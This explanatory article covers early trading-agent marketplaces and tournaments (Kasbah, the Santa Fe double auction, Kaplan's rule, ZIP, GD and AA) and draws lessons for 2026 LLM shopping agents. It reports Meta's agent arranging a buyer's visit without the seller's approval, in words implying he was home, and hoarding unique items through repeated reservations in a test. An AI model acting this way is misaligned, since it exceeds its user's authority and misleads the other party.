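# What earlier software agent marketplaces and competitions teach about LLM agents that transact for users

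## Programs that buy, sell and bargain for people

A software agent is a program that buys, sells or bargains in a market for a person, its user, without asking before each step. Since 1990 researchers have built markets where such programs trade with one another, and have run tournaments to find which programs trade best. For most of that time programmers wrote the agents' rules by hand. In the newer LLM agents, a large language model, which is a program trained on huge amounts of text to read and write text, generates the decisions and messages. OpenAI and Meta both launched LLM agents that shop for people in the autumn of 2026, so the older experiments are now relevant to products with millions of users.

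### The jobs people hand over

*Agent-mediated Electronic Commerce*, a late-1990s survey by Guttman, Moukas and Maes of the MIT Media Laboratory, splits a purchase into six stages: noticing a need, choosing a product, choosing a seller, settling the terms, paying and taking delivery, and judging the result. The agents of the time worked mostly on the middle stages. PersonaLogic took a shopper's requirements and returned only the products that met all of them. Firefly recommended music and books that people with similar tastes had rated highly. BargainFinder compared the price of a CD across nine online shops. Kasbah, MIT's marketplace, let users send out agents to haggle. AuctionBot, an auction server at the University of Michigan, let users write programs that bid. Finding goods, comparing sellers, bargaining and bidding are still the main jobs that people try to delegate.

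Guttman and colleagues thought delegating to an agent was most worthwhile where it saves a lot of time or money and where missing an opportunity would be a serious loss. Delegation is riskier where a poor decision is expensive, as with a car, and harder where users struggle to state their preferences, as when shopping for a gift. Finding out what a user wants and how much they value it is called preference elicitation, and an agent can fail at it even if it bargains flawlessly.

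### Hand-written rules and language models

In *Agent-mediated Electronic Commerce*, Moukas, Guttman and Maes describe a simple rule-based selling agent with three settings: the price the user hopes for, the lowest price the user will take, and a deadline. The agent starts at the hoped-for price and lowers it over time, reaching the minimum around the deadline. For example, if a user hopes to sell a bicycle for 50, will take no less than 20 and has ten days to sell it, a steady decline would lower the price by 3 a day, to 35 after five days. The user can easily predict what the agent will do, but a buyer who works out the rule can too, and would wait for the price to fall.

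Tournament entrants in the 2000s wrote much more elaborate programs, with price forecasts and optimisation routines, but a person still decided in advance which inputs a program would read and which moves it could make. An unexpected kind of message had no effect because the program couldn't read it. Connecting a program to a new shop also took work. BargainFinder's programmers wrote the code to access each store's website by hand and had to repair it whenever the site changed.

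An LLM agent needs much less of this preparation. Ortutay (2026), in *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*, says the language model lets an agent finish a task without explicit step-by-step directions. For example, MoveTheNeedle.news' *Silicon Santa and the art of outsourcing Christmas shopping* (2026) imagines a user who asks for a present under €50, delivered by Christmas Eve, for an uncle who likes woodworking and bad puns and already owns too many clamps. No settings form from 1996 had a field for such details about the recipient.

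Because of this flexibility, nobody can show an LLM agent's behaviour in a simple diagram. The agent may treat the same request differently on two occasions. It also reads whatever the other side writes, including text a seller wrote to influence it.

### Reservation price, surplus and market efficiency

Suppose the lowest price the bicycle's owner will accept is 20 and the highest price a buyer will pay is 50. These limits are their reservation prices. A trader's surplus is the difference between their reservation price and the price agreed. If the two agree on 35, the buyer's surplus is 50 − 35 = 15 and the seller's is 35 − 20 = 15, for a total of 30.

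That total does not depend on the price. At a price of 45, the seller gains 25 and the buyer gains 5, which still adds up to 30. As long as the two sides reach a deal, bargaining over price alone divides the surplus without changing its size.

The total surplus does depend on who trades with whom. If a second buyer, who will pay at most 30, reaches the seller first and settles at 25, both of them gain 5, but the trade creates a surplus of only 10 where 30 was possible. Market efficiency is the surplus all traders obtain as a share of the most they could have obtained, which here is 10/30, or about 33%.

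### Three ways to run a market

In an ascending auction, bidders raise the price of an item until only one is left, and that bidder pays the final price. With the two buyers above, bidding stops at around 30, when the weaker one drops out. When a single item is for sale and a bidder knows what it is worth to them, they can simply stay in until the price reaches their reservation price.

A continuous double auction lets buyers and sellers post or accept prices at any time, and a trade happens whenever one side accepts the other's price. Stock exchanges work roughly this way for most of the day. The hard part for a trader is deciding when to accept, because waiting may bring a better offer or lose the deal.

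In bargaining over several issues, a buyer and seller negotiate price together with terms such as delivery time, warranty or the right to return the goods. They usually differ in how much they care about each issue, so each can concede on what matters less to it and both can benefit.

To bargain in this last way a program needs a utility function, a rule that gives every possible outcome a number for how much the user values it. Say the buyer values the bicycle at 50 and loses 5 for each day of waiting:

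buyer's utility = 50 − price − 5 × days

The seller's utility is the price minus 20, minus another 3 for same-day delivery. A deal at 35 with delivery in two days gives the buyer 5 and the seller 15. Same-day delivery at 40 gives the buyer 10 and the seller 17. Both do better under the second deal, although the buyer pays more, and a buyer's program that considered only price would have rejected it. This result depends on the buyer losing 5 for each day of delay. If the user is in no hurry, the agent has paid extra for speed the user didn't need.

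### Nash equilibrium

An agent's best strategy often depends on what the others do. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no participant gains by changing strategy alone. Suppose two sellers have identical bicycles, each would accept as little as 20, and a single buyer buys the cheaper one, or tosses a coin if the prices match. If both ask 35, they are not in equilibrium, because either could ask 34 and be certain of the sale instead of having an even chance. Neither can gain by changing price alone once both ask 20, since asking more would lose the sale and asking less would mean selling at a loss.

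Both sellers would prefer to ask 50. Agents that should compete but instead coordinate in this way, at the expense of others in the market, are colluding. In a single sale, each seller has a reason to undercut the other. When the same sellers meet repeatedly, one can punish the other's price cut in later rounds, so prices may stay high.

### Four meanings of success

People who report that an agent "did well" may mean any of four things, and the cases often run them together.

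An agent wins a tournament by outscoring whichever other programs entered. One that names a price and never moves collects nearly all the surplus from opponents that give way, so it could easily win a tournament full of them. But if two copies of it bargain with each other, and the seller holds out for 45 while the buyer holds out for 25, they make no deal.

Doing well against any mix of opponents is a much stricter requirement, and a single tournament cannot show that an agent meets it. Researchers get closer by simulating many mixes of strategies to estimate the payoffs, then looking for equilibria among those strategies. This method, called empirical game-theoretic analysis, covers only the strategies the researchers include.

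To serve a user, a program has to find out what that person wants. Tournament organisers usually remove this task by giving each program its reservation prices or utility function, but outside tournaments it causes much of the trouble. EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026) describes the case of Matt Robb, a seller in Toronto who had let Meta's agent answer his messages on Facebook Marketplace by switching on a setting. In late September 2026 the agent arranged for a buyer to collect a keyboard from Robb's building, in words that suggested he was at home. Robb was away and knew nothing about it, and the buyer left without the keyboard after waiting about 20 minutes. The agent had competently found an interested buyer, but Robb had expected to approve any visit.

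What benefits the user can make the whole market less efficient. Journalists at The Verge tested the same agent on The RealReal, a luxury resale site where a shopper can reserve an item for 20 minutes. According to Radar Digital's *Meta AI agent reserves luxury products for hours* (2026), the agent kept renewing its reservations on ten items for hours without buying any of them. An undecided user loses nothing by this and keeps ten options open. But the items were one of a kind, so nobody else could buy them in the meantime, including anyone who would have paid more. This was a staged test, so it doesn't show how often agents do this unprompted.

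High efficiency also doesn't guarantee the user a good deal. If the buyer who values the bicycle most, at 50, pays 49 for it, the market is 100% efficient but that buyer gains only 1.

### A short timeline

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1990 | The Santa Fe Institute holds a tournament for programs that trade in a continuous double auction. |
| 1994 | The MIT Media Laboratory starts its research on agent marketplaces. |
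| 1995 | Andersen Consulting releases BargainFinder. |
| 1996 | Visitors to MIT trade real objects through Kasbah for a day, on 30 October. |
| 2000 | The first Trading Agent Competition sets programs to assemble holiday trips. |
| 2003 | The competition adds a supply chain game. |
| 2010 | The first Automated Negotiating Agents Competition takes place. |
| 2020 | Economists publish simulations in which pricing programs learn to keep prices above the competitive level. |
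| 2025–2026 | Microsoft researchers build Magentic Marketplace, a simulated market of LLM agents, and Anthropic has LLM agents trade its employees' belongings in Project Deal. |
| 2026 | Meta launches Muse on 8 September and OpenAI launches Dots on 29 September. |

### The purchasing agents of 2026

Muse came out in the United States first. *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent* (Constantin, 2026) describes an agent that books travel, fills in forms, negotiates and pays, with a free tier and subscriptions at $20 and $100 a month. It keeps working after the user closes the app. Meta says Muse can haggle on Facebook Marketplace, according to MoveTheNeedle.news. A separate system called Sentinel sits between Muse and the internet. It lets low-risk steps through and asks the user before consequential ones.

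Payment is such a step. GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026), which covers the 24 November launch, reports that Muse stops for the user's approval before every purchase, even if the user has already connected the shop and saved a card. One payment route uses a virtual card that works only for the approved purchase, so the agent never sees the real card number. This protects the card but does less to prevent a wrong order. GeekRadar points out that the total can look right when the shoe size is wrong, so the user has to notice the mistake.

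OpenAI's Dots work inside ChatGPT. They browse, send email and make purchases within the limits of the accounts a user connects. At first they came only with the $100-a-month Pro plan. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI extended them on 2 December to the $20 Plus plan and to the UK, Switzerland and the European Economic Area. In *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, OpenAI gives the example of an agent that notices a television the user recently bought is on sale for $300 less, checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user approves.

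Dots pay through ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI launched for American Pro subscribers on 13 November. American Plus subscribers could also use it from 2 December, according to Ortiz (2026) in *Dots opens up*. The user reviews the items and the total, picks a card and confirms with a security check such as a fingerprint. Steele (2026) reports in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* that OpenAI's goal is to give the agents more control eventually. Steele also notes that some retailers and service providers ban AI agents from their platforms.

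Both products search, compare and exchange messages on their own, then return the decision to the user at checkout. An approval step at checkout does not cover every commitment an agent can make. It would not have helped Robb, whose agent promised a meeting but spent no money.

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told analysts on 21 October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up the company's Muse agent, that a quarter of them used it daily, and that shopping was the most common use, with an average purchase above $200. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*, also reports that Meta plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps them complete a sale. This gives Meta a financial interest in whether users buy and, if the fees differ between sellers, in where they buy. That interest differs from the interest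 of a user who wants the cheapest offer or wants to be talked out of the purchase.

For now, these agents mostly use websites designed for people. Meta is working with partners including Shopify and Walmart on the Personal Agent Protocol, a standard that would let a consumer's agent deal directly with a business's agent. Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, expects adoption to be uneven because many businesses are wary of giving up their direct relationship with customers. Where businesses do adopt it, programs will represent both the buyer and the seller in ordinary purchases, as they did in the trades of the 1990 Santa Fe tournament.

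## The Santa Fe double auction tournament and its later retests

By the late 1980s economists knew from laboratory experiments that people trade very efficiently in a double auction, but nobody had worked out mathematically how traders ought to behave in one. The Santa Fe Institute tried a competition instead, for which Richard Palmer, John Rust and John Miller invited programs from business students, computer scientists, economists and professional traders. They took the idea from the political scientist Robert Axelrod's tournament of programs playing the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate with or betray the other. In the Santa Fe Institute's *Double Auction Tournament* (1989), a handbook for entrants, the organisers asked whether complex strategies would beat simple ones and said they could not predict the answer.

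The Santa Fe Institute offered a $10,000 prize fund, part of it from IBM. Its call for entries promised to divide the money in proportion to the trading profit each program earned over many games, so there was no bonus for coming first and a mediocre program still earned something. In *Characterizing effective trading strategies*, Rust, Miller and Palmer (1994) compared the 30 programs that took part in 1990 and 1991.

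### Posting and accepting

The programs traded tokens with no use outside the game. Each buyer received a private value for each token it might buy, and each seller received a private cost for each token it might sell, up to four per trading period. These values and costs were the programs' reservation prices, and a program's score was the surplus it earned. Values and costs stayed the same for several consecutive periods, so a program could apply what it learned in one period to the next.

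A true continuous double auction lets traders act at any moment. To keep programs on different computers synchronised, the organisers alternated two steps. In the posting step, every buyer could name a price above the best bid so far, and every seller a price below the best offer so far. In the accepting step, only the holders of the best bid and the best offer could act, each by accepting the other's price. If both accepted, the computer picked one acceptance at random. The trade took place at the accepted price, and then both prices disappeared and posting began again.

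The handbook gives an example in which a seller whose first token cost 100 opens at 410, while the best bid is 75. Over the next two posting steps, the best bid rises to 130 and then 175, and the best offer falls to 330 and then 250, the last of these made by the same seller. The seller accepts the bid of 175 and earns 75. If the buyer had accepted first, the price would have been 250 and the seller would have earned 150. A trader who accepts while the gap between bid and offer is wide gives the whole gap to the other side. But if the seller waits, a rival may undercut the offer in the next posting step.

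The organisers noticed that, to get around this, a program could "hang behind" the leaders until a trade seemed imminent and then jump in. They thought this would require good knowledge of how the other traders were likely to behave. The winning strategy turned out to be much the same idea, but it needed much less knowledge than they expected.

### Kaplan's rule

The winner was Todd Kaplan's entry, now usually known as Kaplan's Sniper. It stays silent while the others bid. Foresight's *Studies of interactions between human traders and Algorithmic Trading Systems*, a 2011 review for the British government, and Posada and López-Paredes (2008), in *How to Choose the Bidding Strategy in Continuous Double Auctions*, give slightly different versions of its conditions. Put together, a Kaplan buyer takes the best offer when any of these is true:

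1. The offer is below the lowest price at which anybody traded in the previous period.
2. The gap between the best bid and the best offer is a small fraction of the offer, and the offer is below the highest price of the previous period.
3. The period is almost over.

The deal must also leave the buyer a minimum profit. A Kaplan seller follows the equivalent rules for selling. In the version Posada and López-Paredes simulated, "small" meant a gap of roughly 1% to 4% of the offer, and "almost over" meant that 5% to 15% of the period remained.

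Suppose a Kaplan buyer values a token at 260, and last period's trade prices ranged from 180 to 220. It takes an offer of 175 at once. If the best offer is 210 and the best bid is 170, it waits, because the gap is 19% of the offer. Once the bid rises to 205, the gap falls to 2.4% and the buyer accepts the offer of 210. It refuses an offer of 230 for most of the period, then takes it near the end because the trade would still make a profit of 30.

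Under the Santa Fe rules, only the holder of the best bid could accept an offer, so a buyer that had not yet bid had to do so first. It could bid the price of the standing offer, which beat every lower bid and gave it the right to buy.

The rule takes little computation and needs no forecast. It uses last period's prices to judge what a good price is, and it waits while the other traders concede. Once the gap between bid and ask is small, accepting sacrifices almost nothing. People who trade in laboratory markets show a similar pattern. As Posada and López-Paredes point out, the economist Vernon Smith found in 1962 that the side that has to name prices tends to get worse deals.

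Rust and colleagues found that, in many kinds of market, this simple rule of thumb significantly outperformed programs that predicted prices statistically, solved optimisation problems or used learning algorithms. It did no obvious damage to the market either. Miller, Palmer and Rust (1992) report that prices typically converged to the competitive price, at which buyers want exactly as many tokens as sellers will sell, and that the market was nearly 100% efficient.

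### When most traders wait

Kaplan's program depended on other traders to find the price. According to Foresight, in a market of only Kaplan traders, no trader acts until the clock triggers a burst of trading, at prices that bear no particular relation to the competitive price.

Posada and López-Paredes measured how many such traders a market can support. They simulated ten buyers and ten sellers, each with ten units to trade, over 15 periods. Every trader used Kaplan's rule or one of two strategies that do post prices, ZIP and GD. A ZIP trader, designed by the computer scientist Dave Cliff, adds a profit margin to its reservation price, so a seller with a reservation price of $2.00 and a 10% margin asks $2.20. It then raises or lowers the margin based on which prices succeed. A GD trader, designed by the economists Steve Gjerstad and John Dickhaut, uses recent trading to estimate how likely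 each price is to be accepted, and picks the price with the highest expected gain. If a seller with a cost of 20 estimates a 90% chance of acceptance at 30, 60% at 40 and 20% at 50, the expected gains are 9, 12 and 6, so it asks 40.

Efficiency was near 100% when most traders used ZIP or GD. It fell once more than half used Kaplan's rule, and approached zero as their share approached 100%. The fall to zero is partly due to how Posada and López-Paredes wrote the rule, because their Kaplan traders never post a price of their own, even at the deadline, and so have nothing to accept from one another. When Kaplan traders made up half or more of the market, prices failed to settle unless those traders were split evenly between buyers and sellers.

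The Kaplan traders earned more than the ZIP and GD traders in every mix, so a trader looking for the most profitable strategy will pick the one that harms the market. To test this, the two researchers let traders with below-average profits copy whichever strategy had earned the most in the previous period. Kaplan's rule spread through the population, trading shrank and the market sometimes collapsed. In other runs, each trader used only its own past trades to judge whether another strategy would have earned more, with no information about other traders' profits. The traders moved away from the mixes dominated by Kaplan's rule, and efficiency rose.

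The old tournament was protected against this because its 30 entrants had each written a different program, whereas Muse's millions of users all have the same agent. If Muse's developers found that waiting for others to name a price was profitable, a single software update could make the strategy common before anyone had seen how it performs when many agents use it.

### Traders that bid at random

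In 1993 the economists Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder asked how much of a double auction's efficiency comes from clever traders and how much from the rules of the market. They ran five markets with people, then repeated them with two kinds of programs that had no strategy. Both kinds named random prices, but the second never named one that could produce a loss. For example, a buyer of the second kind that valued an item at 50 would bid anything from 0 to 50.

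The completely random traders produced noise. The ones that could not make a loss were almost as efficient as the human traders, and their prices drifted towards the competitive price within each period. The bicycle example in the previous section shows why. A buyer whose limit is 50 bids above 30 two times in five, while a buyer whose limit is 30 never does. The auction sells to a high bid, so the bicycle tends to go to the person who values it most, even though neither buyer is trying to achieve anything.

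The random traders did differ from people in how they divided the gains. Gode and Sunder compared each trader's profit with what that trader would have earned if every trade had happened at the competitive price. People's profits came close to this benchmark, while the random traders' profits varied widely around it. In a 1994 follow-up, they asked their human traders to write programs, which then traded among themselves. According to Foresight, these programs were no more efficient than the random ones and needed even more bids and offers to complete each trade.

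Cliff replied in 1997 that the random traders' success depended on the markets Gode and Sunder had used. An experimenter can calculate these traders' average price in advance from the reservation prices handed out, and in Gode and Sunder's markets it happened to be at or near the competitive price. Cliff showed, first on paper and then in simulation, that the average can be far from the competitive price when supply and demand respond to price at very different rates, or when all buyers share one reservation price, all sellers share another, and one side outnumbers the other. Economists had used markets like these since the 1960s.

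In a market with eleven sellers who would each accept as little as 20 and six buyers who would each pay up to 50, five sellers cannot sell, so real sellers would undercut one another until the price was close to 20. Random sellers don't respond to competition. If their asking prices range from 20 to 50, deals occur throughout that range, at an average price well above 20. Foresight, which Cliff co-wrote, concludes that random traders in such a market would also score badly on efficiency. Posada and López-Paredes treat the failure as one of prices only, and in this example they are right. All six buyers can still get a unit, and each deal creates a surplus of 30 at any price, so efficiency is 100% even though the buyers pay far too much.

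Cliff designed ZIP as a minimal repair, with only enough learning to bring prices back to the competitive level. A high efficiency score for a market of LLM agents is weak evidence that the agents trade well, because programs that pick numbers at random can also get one. Comparing each agent's gains with a sensible benchmark is more informative.

### People and programs in one market

*Agent-human interactions in the continuous double auction* (Das, Hanson, Kephart and Tesauro, 2001) reports the first double auction to include both people and programs, which researchers had previously studied in separate markets. Each of the six sessions, held at an IBM laboratory, had equal numbers of people and programs. All the programs in a session used the same strategy, either ZIP or a modified GD.

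A program can act far faster than a person can type, so the IBM team made its programs sleep between actions. In five sessions, the programs slept for about one second but woke early whenever anyone posted a price or traded. In the sixth, they slept for about five seconds and woke early only for a trade.

The programs did better than the people in all six sessions, earning an average surplus of 10,381 against 7,358. This 41% difference overstates their advantage, because the two groups do not seem to have had equal opportunities. A more useful measure is each group's surplus as a percentage of what it would have earned at the competitive price. Foresight reports 102.6% for the programs and 87.6% for the people, which puts the programs about 17% ahead. A group can exceed 100% by selling above the competitive price or buying below it, at the expense of its trading partners.

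Das and colleagues had not expected this, because both groups had come close to perfect efficiency when they traded among themselves. They were also surprised that prices in the mixed sessions stayed far from the competitive level.

Speed is the obvious explanation, and Foresight considers it the main one. The experiment's format may also have contributed. IBM followed Smith's design from the 1960s, in which all traders receive their reservation prices at the same moment, so a fast program can probably take the best deals before most people have read their screens. When the Foresight researchers fed the orders into the market gradually, the programs were no longer clearly superior. When they slowed the programs to human timescales, the market behaved differently, but they had too few sessions to be confident about how. The programs also won IBM's own slow session, which is evidence against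 speed being the whole explanation. But that was a single session, and five seconds is still a short time for a person to read a list of bids, decide and type.

The number of orders a program can handle at once also matters. In the mixed markets of *Why Robots Failed*, people outperformed programs that handled one order at a time under some conditions, but never those that handled several at once.

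In 2003, the economists Jens Grossklags and Carsten Schmidt tested whether it matters if people know that programs are present in a market. They ran 18 sessions, six for each of three set-ups, with programs that followed a simple strategy of profiting from price differences. The market was more efficient than one with people alone when participants knew about the programs, and less efficient when they did not. They also warned that results vary a lot from session to session and that nobody should rely heavily on a single one. This warning applies to IBM's study, which had one session with fast ZIP traders and one with slow ones.

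The 17% figure should not be applied to shopping agents. The IBM programs knew exactly what each unit was worth to them and competed on speed in a market lasting minutes. An LLM agent haggling over a sofa does not have either advantage to the same degree. However, the IBM programs gained partly at the expense of the people in the same market, and that lesson does apply to shopping agents. A study that reports only how well agents' users did would miss that loss.

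### Simulating every mix of strategies

By 2002 there were several good strategies but no agreed way to rank them. A strategy's profit depends on what the other traders use, as Kaplan's rule shows. William Walsh, Rajarshi Das, Gerald Tesauro and Jeffrey Kephart of IBM responded with an early empirical game-theoretic analysis of ZIP, GD and Kaplan traders.

The researchers choose a short list of strategies and simulate every possible mix of them many times, because luck affects any one run. They tabulate the average profit each strategy earns in each mix, then search the table for Nash equilibria, the mixes in which no trader would gain by being the only one to switch strategies.

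If 20 traders each pick one of three strategies, there are 3²⁰ ways to assign them, or about 3.5 billion. Most of these are duplicates. If traders are interchangeable, only the number using each strategy matters, and the count for *n* traders and three strategies is

(*n* + 1)(*n* + 2) / 2

For 20 traders this is 21 × 22 / 2 = 231, which a computer can manage easily.

Here is an example of the final search with invented numbers. Eight of the 20 traders wait, as Kaplan's does, and earn 50 each, while the other twelve post prices and earn 48 each. According to the table, if one of the twelve switched to waiting, it would be one of nine waiting traders and earn only 46. If one of the eight switched to posting prices, it would earn 47 instead of 50. No trader gains by switching alone, so the mix of eight and twelve is an equilibrium, even though the waiting traders earn more.

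Reducing billions of cases to 231 treats buyers and sellers as interchangeable, but Posada and López-Paredes found that it matters which side the Kaplan traders are on. Counting the sides separately, with ten buyers and ten sellers, gives 66 mixes on each side and 66 × 66 = 4,356 combinations in all.

Even when results are counted carefully, simulations disagree about which strategy does best. The IBM group found that modified GD generally beat the other strategies, including Kaplan's rule. In Posada and López-Paredes's simulations, Kaplan's rule earned more than GD in every mix of strategies. Iain Toft, who repeated several of the published contests for a 2007 doctoral thesis, found that ZIP sometimes beat modified GD. Toft also could not reproduce another team's reported success with a strategy that had 34 adjustable settings, and attributed the failure to the difficulty of configuring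 it. Small differences in how researchers write a strategy or set up a market can evidently change the ranking.

### The best strategy in a market that keeps moving

Researchers nevertheless kept claiming that one strategy was the best. Tesauro and Das claimed the strongest known performance for modified GD in 2001, and a year later Tesauro and Jonathan Bredin suggested that their extended version, GDX, might be the best published strategy. Perukrishnen Vytelingum introduced Adaptive-Aggressive (AA) in 2006. De Luca and Cliff tested AA against people and programs in *Human-Agent Auction Interactions* (2011) and made almost the same claim for it as Tesauro and Bredin had for GDX.

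Cliff later challenged that claim in *Exhaustive Testing of Trader-agents in Realistically Dynamic Continuous Double Auction Markets* (2019). He noted that these contests had all kept close to Smith's 1962 experiment. The competitive price stayed fixed for long stretches, with at most an occasional jump, and in most of the contests all traders received new orders at the same moment. In real markets, the competitive price keeps changing and orders arrive at different times. The contests were also fairly small. IBM's experiment with people had six sessions, and the main paper on AA reported about 25,000 simulated ones. Daniel Vach, a student, had already found in 2015 that either AA or GDX could win, depending on how many traders used each.

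Cliff ran more than 3.4 million sessions in which AA competed against ZIP, Gode and Sunder's random traders, and a "shaver" that improves on the best price on its own side of the market by one cent whenever it can do so without a loss. With twelve buyers and twelve sellers, and the same mix on both sides, there are 455 possible mixes of the four strategies, and Cliff ran each one 100 times.

In markets built like Smith's, AA still looked stronger than ZIP. The two earned about the same when in the minority, and AA earned more when in the majority. But across all the mixes of four strategies, the differences in profit were tiny compared with the variation between sessions. Even the random trader and the shaver earned about as much as the other two. The shaver, much like Kaplan's program, relies on others to find the price and then improves on their offers by one cent.

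Cliff next made the competitive price move continuously, following one day's recorded prices for each of six assets, including IBM shares, copper and crude oil. Orders arrived at random times. Over 1.7 million sessions, AA came third of the four for all six assets, well behind ZIP and the shaver.

The original AA estimates the competitive price by averaging recent trades, so its estimate lags when the price moves. Cliff replaced the average with an estimate based on current bids and offers, which should have helped, but AA still lost. Cliff attributes this to "methodological over-fitting", meaning that researchers had repeated one experimental design for so long that, perhaps without realising it, they had built a strategy to suit it.

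This is persuasive, but the comparison is partly confounded. In the Smith-style sessions, buyers had many different limit prices, and so did sellers. In the sessions with recorded prices, all buyers shared one limit at any moment and all sellers shared another, ten cents lower. So Cliff changed the shape of supply and demand as well as making them vary over time, and he had shown in 1997 how much the shape can matter. The AA that lost was also Cliff's adaptation, one of the strategies that beat it was his own ZIP, and GDX did not take part. The results refute the claim that AA is best everywhere, but they are less conclusive about why it lost.

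Cliff argues that tests on this scale should be normal, since all of the simulations took only a couple of weeks on rented computers. They ran that quickly because each trader was just a few lines of arithmetic. An LLM agent has to run its model for every decision, so millions of sessions would cost vastly more. Developers will be tempted to run far fewer, all in one convenient kind of market. AA's reputation came from tests in that kind of market, where even 25,000 sessions did not reveal its weakness.

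## Kasbah: the MIT agent marketplace

Kasbah's users had to decide for themselves what a mug or a CD was worth, whereas researchers in the double auction experiments told every trader what each token was worth to it. *Kasbah*, Chavez and Maes's 1996 paper on the first prototype, compares its selling agent to a classified ad that goes out, finds buyers and haggles with them. The group at the MIT Media Laboratory ran two public trials. Conference guests traded busily in a one-day trial, but a trial with the whole university that lasted several months produced hardly any trading.

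### What users chose

In the one-day trial, a seller chose one of nine items, a desired price, a lowest acceptable price and one of three strategies. Buyers did the same, but set a highest acceptable price instead of a lowest. The organisers set everyone's deadline at 5 pm.

The strategy determined how quickly the agent moved from the desired price towards the user's limit, which it reached at the deadline. Chavez (1997), in *Kasbah*, a thesis with the same title as the paper, gives this formula for a selling agent:

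price = desired − (desired − lowest) × (*t* / *T*)ᴺ

Here *t* is the time since the user created the agent and *T* is the total time it has to sell. *N* is 1 for the "anxious" strategy, 2 for "cool-headed" and 3 for "greedy" (or "frugal", for a buyer). Suppose a seller asks 50 and will accept as little as 20. Halfway through the agent's selling time, (*t* / *T*)ᴺ is 1/2, 1/4 or 1/8, so the agent has lowered its price by 15, 7.50 or 3.75.

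| Time | Anxious | Cool-headed | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 am | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 pm | 35 | 42.50 | 46.25 |
| 4 pm | 25 | 29.17 | 32.64 |
| 5 pm | 20 | 20 | 20 |

All three end at 20, but the greedy agent makes over 40% of its total concession in the last hour.

### Two messages

Agents could send each other only two kinds of message. An agent could ask for another's current price, or offer a deal at a stated price, which the other agent answered with yes or no. A yes bound both agents and, in the one-day trial, their users too.

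The marketplace gave every agent one turn before giving any agent another. On its turn, a selling agent asked the buyer with the highest current offer for its price. If that was higher than the seller's asking price, the seller proposed a deal at the buyer's price. Otherwise it proposed its own. A seller that had come down to 30 and a buyer that had gone up to 36 therefore traded at 36 if the seller's turn came first and at 30 if the buyer's did.

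Asking for the buyer's price before making an offer was an improvement on the prototype. Chavez and Maes print a log from the prototype in which a selling agent starts at 100 and sells an ace of spades for 79. By the price formula, the buyer would have paid about 83 by then, but the seller didn't check before offering 79.

A Kasbah agent had to reveal its current price to anyone who asked, but its messages could not include its price limit. LLM agents have no such built-in protection. *BazaarBench* (2026), a benchmark of second-hand markets run by LLM agents, tells its agents in prose not to reveal the user's true maximum price or urgency, but a language model can fail to follow that instruction.

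Smith (1998) argues in *Kasbah@MIT*, a thesis on the later campus version, that buyers are unlikely to wait for a seller's price to fall, because they don't know the seller's deadline, lowest price or strategy. That argument is weaker for the one-day trial, in which all agents had the same deadline.

### One day in October 1996

Chavez, Dreilinger and colleagues describe the trial of 30 October 1996 in *A Real-Life Experiment in Creating an Agent Marketplace*. The 171 participants were industry guests at a symposium. Many were not technical, and none had come across Kasbah before. Each received three objects and 50 "bits" of play money. The goods included mugs, cameras, watches and boxes of chocolates. A bottle of wine cost 70 bits at the end of the day, so a guest who wanted one had to sell something first. Guests set up their agents at 20 kiosks, and a pager told them when an agent had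 made a deal. Project Deal later used a similar idea, with language models trading employees' belongings.

Between 11 am and 5 pm, the guests created 625 agents, of which 510 made deals. Each trade takes a buying agent and a selling agent, so there were about 255 trades. The 82% success rate overstates how well the system worked, because the organisers added their own agents shortly before closing to hand out the remaining goods. They also ran a desk that used spare goods and money to complete a deal whenever one side failed to turn up. The trial therefore couldn't show how often people would back out of deals their agents had made.

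Users supervised their agents closely, even though Kasbah was meant to save people time. They changed or deleted agents 6.5 times on average, or nearly twice for every agent they created. Some skipped talks to stand at the kiosks and follow the trading.

The supervision also makes the results by strategy hard to interpret. Anxious buying agents raise their offers sooner than frugal ones, so they should make more deals but pay more. This was true for mugs. About 90% of anxious agents bought one, compared with 65% of frugal agents, and the anxious agents paid about 45 on average, compared with 25. For most other goods, however, the frugal agents made deals more often.

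Chavez suggests that the owners of frugal agents got tired of waiting and changed the price settings enough for their agents to make deals. Those deals would count as successes for a strategy the users had overruled. Users also chose their own starting prices and limits, so frugal and anxious agents may have differed in more than their strategy. Data on how long each agent took to make a deal might have helped separate these effects, but the team did not record it properly.

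The two accounts differ even on how popular each strategy was. Chavez and colleagues report that most agents were anxious and very few were frugal or greedy, while Chavez's thesis lists cool-headed as the least popular choice. The thesis also reports that anxious buyers paid less than frugal ones, then concludes that frugal agents get better deals, so the first statement is probably a mistake. The trial is poor evidence about which strategy works best.

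### Overspending, a rumour and side deals

Some guests' agents agreed to buy more than the guests could afford. A few guests had misunderstood how their agents negotiated, some were counting on sales that didn't happen, and others assumed they could get credit or didn't take play money seriously. The system allowed this overspending because each agent applied only its own spending limit. Someone with 50 bits and three buying agents, each allowed to spend 40, could end up owing 120.

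Chavez and colleagues discuss several remedies. One is to limit the agents' combined offers to the money the user has. This prevents overspending unless the user also spends money in person, but three agents sharing 50 bits could offer only about 17 each and might buy nothing. Another is to link the agents, so that when one makes a deal the others stop. All three can then offer the full 50, but this suits only a user who wants just one of the three items. The team left this feature out because it would have taken too long to teach the guests. Chavez's thesis adds an agent that buys only after another has sold, which would have helped guests who were relying on future sales.

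Modern approval steps only partly solve this problem. If several agents ask the user to approve purchases one at a time, each purchase may look affordable even when the total is not. The user or the software still has to track how much the other agents have committed to spend.

At around 12:30 pm a guest spread a false rumour that everyone would get a free watch at the end of the day. People rushed to lower the prices their watch-buying agents would offer, and the price of watches plummeted. It recovered once someone pointed out that the rumour was false. The rumour could reach the agents only through the settings their users changed. An LLM agent that reads messages could pick up a false rumour directly.

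Prices generally rose later in the day because the guests' play money would soon be worthless. Those with fewer than 70 bits couldn't buy wine, so they spent their money on whatever they could get.

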